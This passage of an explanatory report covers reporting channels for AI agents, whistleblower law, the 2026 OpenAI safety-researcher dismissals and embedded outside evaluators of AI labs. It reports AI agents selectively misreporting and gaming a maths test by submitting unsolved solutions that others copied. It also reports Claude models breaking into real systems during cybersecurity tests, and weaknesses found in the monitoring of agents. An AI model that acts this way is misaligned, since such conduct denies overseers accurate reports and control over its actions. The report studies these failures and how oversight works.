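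A report that is true but selective is harder to detect. An agent might report a missed formatting rule and leave out a serious violation, which would make it look cooperative. The operator can check for this by taking failures it found by other means, such as through its contradiction queue, and counting how many the agent had already reported. Counting the agent's reports alone would not expose the omissions.

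Evidence is mixed on whether agents would use a reporting channel when it matters. In a Google DeepMind experiment in 2026, 100 agents worked on 71 hard maths problems and were told to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit a solution without solving the problem, and others copied it. After another agent exposed the cheating, about a quarter of the agents began checking proofs, organised a boycott and alerted people through a tool meant for reporting technical bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*, 24 agents opposed the cheating and 14 took part.

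During the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, only about five or six agents considered reporting it, and none did, according to Diario Popular. DeepMind's agents had a reporting tool and an explicit warning about the rules, which may have helped. But the tasks and the models' training may also have differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Gomez points out that an instruction or a tool may do little against behaviour that training has strongly reinforced, and the two Gemini models that kept cheating could be examples.

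Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, fears that training AI systems to watch each other constantly could lead to pervasive automated surveillance, RBC-Ukraine reports. He would prefer developers to teach them to cooperate. His objection applies more to hotlines for accusing other agents, and to agents that secretly report their users, than to Gomez's tool. An agent can report a broken test, which is an obstacle in its own work, without monitoring anyone.

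## Protection for staff and outside evaluators who report problems

Unlike an AI agent, an employee who reports a fault has a salary and career to lose, and the person best placed to punish the employee is often the one the report is about. The clerk who saw a manager change $400 to $40 in the shop's database may have to go on working under that manager.

The clerk's report should go to someone who can act on it and had no part in the matter, such as the head of internal audit. The clerk should be allowed to withhold their name, although in a department of three people the manager may guess it from the details. The recipient should have to reply by a fixed date, because otherwise the company can collect reports and ignore them. The law should forbid the company from punishing the clerk for reporting. If the head of internal audit protects the manager, the clerk needs someone outside the company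 to turn to. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots confidentiality and an outside recipient, but its limited immunity binds only the FAA and would not stop an airline from dismissing a pilot.

### Complaints to the audit committee

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company could collapse in accounting scandals. Within days, a lawyer at Enron's outside law firm advised that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The same firm reviewed her warning, although it had worked on some of the transactions in question. It saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron was bankrupt by December.

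Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of every company listed on an American stock exchange to have a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous complaints from employees. The committee consists of board members who are independent of the managers and oversee the outside auditor, so a complaint need not pass through the people who prepared the accounts.

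Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee dismissed for reporting can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department takes too long. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee does not also have to prove intent to retaliate, which is hard to prove because employers rarely write it down.

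The Act doesn't require the committee to tell an employee what it did about a complaint. It also covers only financial wrongdoing, so an engineer who thinks an AI model is dangerous would have to argue that the company had misled its investors about the danger.

### An ethics line at Wells Fargo

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had an ethics line for reporting such conduct, but several former employees told CNNMoney that it had dismissed them after they used the line. One of them, Bill Bado, called the line and emailed the human resources department in September 2013. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness.

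A manager looking for a pretext can find a minor fault in almost anyone's record, so the burden of proof in Sarbanes-Oxley matters. Still, the lateness may have been a real problem, and the eight days could be a coincidence. Wells Fargo said it did not tolerate retaliation.

In a similar case, the Department of Labor ordered the bank in April 2017 to reinstate a manager from the Los Angeles area and pay about $5.4 million. The manager had received good appraisals before reporting suspected fraud by two bankers to superiors and the ethics line. In 2010 the bank gave the manager 90 days to find another position there, then dismissed the manager. The bank said it would contest the order. The order came about seven years after the events, and few employees can wait that long for a salary.

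### Do internal reports prevent trouble?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports made by employees of American listed companies through one hotline supplier, NAVEX Global. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and fines the company faced afterwards, controlling for differences such as size. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one that gets more reports than five in six others, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

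The result is good evidence against many managers' view that a large number of reports is a bad sign. If reports mainly reflected misconduct, companies with more of them should have faced more lawsuits later. The result is weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits. A company that treats its staff well may receive more reports because people trust it and face fewer lawsuits because it behaves better, in which case a better hotline would not reduce lawsuits. All the companies had also chosen to buy a system from the same supplier. A company can also reduce its lawsuits by settling complaints quietly, without reducing its misconduct.

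The 2024 edition of *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected from its members. Tips uncovered 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. More than half of the tips came from employees. The survey includes only frauds that were detected and investigated, so it can't show how many no one reported. Tips may also uncover a smaller share of failures by AI agents, because an embezzler usually has colleagues who can notice something odd, while an agent may make a mistake that no person sees.

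### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Departing employees are useful witnesses because they no longer need the company's approval. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise itself, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, gave up equity to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

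Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have existed. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and those who had signed could not tell anyone why they were silent.

After the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, an outside investigation cleared the way for his return to the board. Transformer reports that The Washington Post found the investigation gave the company's employees no confidential way to share information with investigators.

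In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it concerns illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
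- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. But a hotline is only the internal part of what the signatories wanted, and it doesn't help an employee whose complaint is about the people who decide how to handle complaints.

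### Laws for people who report AI risks

California's SB 53 meets part of this request. Since January 2026 it has required large developers of the most capable models to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must send whoever made a report a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. Sarbanes-Oxley has no equivalent to the monthly update, which gives the employee early notice if nothing is happening.

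SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. A salesperson or office cleaner who came across evidence of danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers breaches of the law. The danger must also be specific, substantial and connected to a catastrophe. The Act sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovered that an agent had misreported thousands of refunds would not qualify for SB 53's protection on that ground.

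The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who report breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026, so for its first eight months the tool offered confidentiality without that legal protection.

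American federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. Both bills went to committee. They would let people report a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law, and would stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up this right.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Reply | Outside recipient |
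|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | None required | Federal agencies and Congress |
| California, SB 53 | Safety-risk staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Monthly updates | State attorney general and federal authorities |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Receipt within 7 days and an answer within 3 months | Public authorities, and the press in some cases |
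| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, illegal acts and serious dangers from AI | None required | Federal agencies and Congress |

None of the American laws names outside evaluators as recipients of reports, even though they are often the outsiders who know an AI company's systems best and talk most with its safety staff. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was largely about such conversations.

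### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a week before the case became public on October 8. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in public, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter had told The Wall Street Journal that the three allegedly gave confidential information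 to an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason for the firing, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave it orally, without saying what the offending message was or when Korbak had sent it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reports being accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this to mean leaking the company's intellectual property, and denies having done so. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents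 before sharing them.

The two sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason. They disagree about whether it broke a rule and whether OpenAI used the rule as a pretext. The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has not published the messages or named the policy, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and has legitimate reasons, but it means outsiders can't test the charge. The researchers have their own reputations to defend and, if Korbak is right about the lack of detail, may not know what evidence OpenAI has. Mowshowitz, a commentator openly sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that the company could have had a good reason that it can't easily share.

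An independent reviewer with the investigation file could probably have resolved much of the dispute. The company's Safety and Security Committee would be one candidate, if it had no part in the decision. The researchers made a simpler request, asking OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. A written rule would help whichever account is true, because employees would know what they could send to METR and the company could point to the exact rule someone had broken.

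SB 53 would offer only partial protection in a case like this. It covers a warning to a manager about a catastrophic danger, so it might cover some of what Korbak reports saying inside the company. A disclosure to METR would apparently not be covered, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on what OpenAI intended. Wang wrote that staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. We can't tell whether this happened, because there is no before-and-after count of reports like the one for Dutch air traffic controllers. Some people still spoke out. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. But he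 had to give up his job, and with it any access to new evidence.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private files

Outside evaluators have less to fear from an AI company than its employees do, because the company does not pay their salaries. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The main difficulty for outside evaluators is that they see only what the company shows them.

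The access that outside evaluators get can vary, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, had been low in July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes examples that Anthropic left out of the public one.

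Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of the public version could have accepted the same conclusion for the wrong reason. This will matter when models become more capable, because limited ability will no longer keep the risk low.

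Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Readers still can't see the examples and have to trust the reviewers' judgement of them.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It compared the two versions of the risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about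 twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions prevented it from publishing more detailed figures. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found some that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic might have taken longer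 to notice the missing transcripts if it had not needed to give them to METR.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's and does not have to ask for each document. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In the negotiations that followed, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

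Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share design details when a question justifies it, and that METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

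Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, without revealing the redacted content. This is a large improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed altogether.

Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators fewer rights than METR. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge, but they see less than METR does. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review. Because the company decides whether to move an evaluator to a higher tier, a new evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms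 with it.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are clearest, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

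| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
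| Publication | No veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

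Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because those may be OpenAI's most capable models and outsiders have no other way to test them. But its unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions there. This lets Transluce report to a body above the managers whose work it is assessing, as Sarbanes-Oxley provides for accounting complaints.

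The rules on how assessors talk to employees are the main weakness for anyone who wants to report a problem. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore could not discuss a complaint about a manager in any depth without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also points out that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat system, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

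According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But if the only evidence is what people remember of a meeting, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined, so readers at least know where to ask questions.

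Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not choose which staff the assessors may meet or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes largely match those the evaluators have published. Even limited access can be productive. METR reports that in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents after three weeks inside the company.

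No law obliges either company to host these evaluators, so the arrangements depend on contracts and continued goodwill. The two OpenAI pilots in the table end within months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI could get rid of an inconvenient evaluator by letting the contract end and not offering another.

### How bank examiners differ

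Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners have legal power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, keeps permanent teams at the largest ones. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit whom they interview or end their stay, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The OCC can also order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish a finding and hope that Anthropic acts on it.

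METR has one advantage over these bank examiners because its readers will see its conclusions, apart from the redactions. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so customers do not learn what the examiners think of their bank.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. They have to read its internal reports while designing their own tests, so they will leave much unread. More staff or AI reviewers would help, although the AI reviewers that read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation made errors.

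Examiners need protection too, sometimes from their own employer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied that the firing was related to the finding. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. An evaluator at METR or Apollo could face similar pressure if a harsh report threatened their organisation's access to a company.

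A regulator with legal power and a permanent on-site presence may also fail to follow up on what employees report. In 2017 the OCC reviewed its supervision of Wells Fargo and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales targets. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge of the branches, but the review found no sign that they had investigated the cause or made the bank do so, and staff went on opening unauthorised accounts for years.
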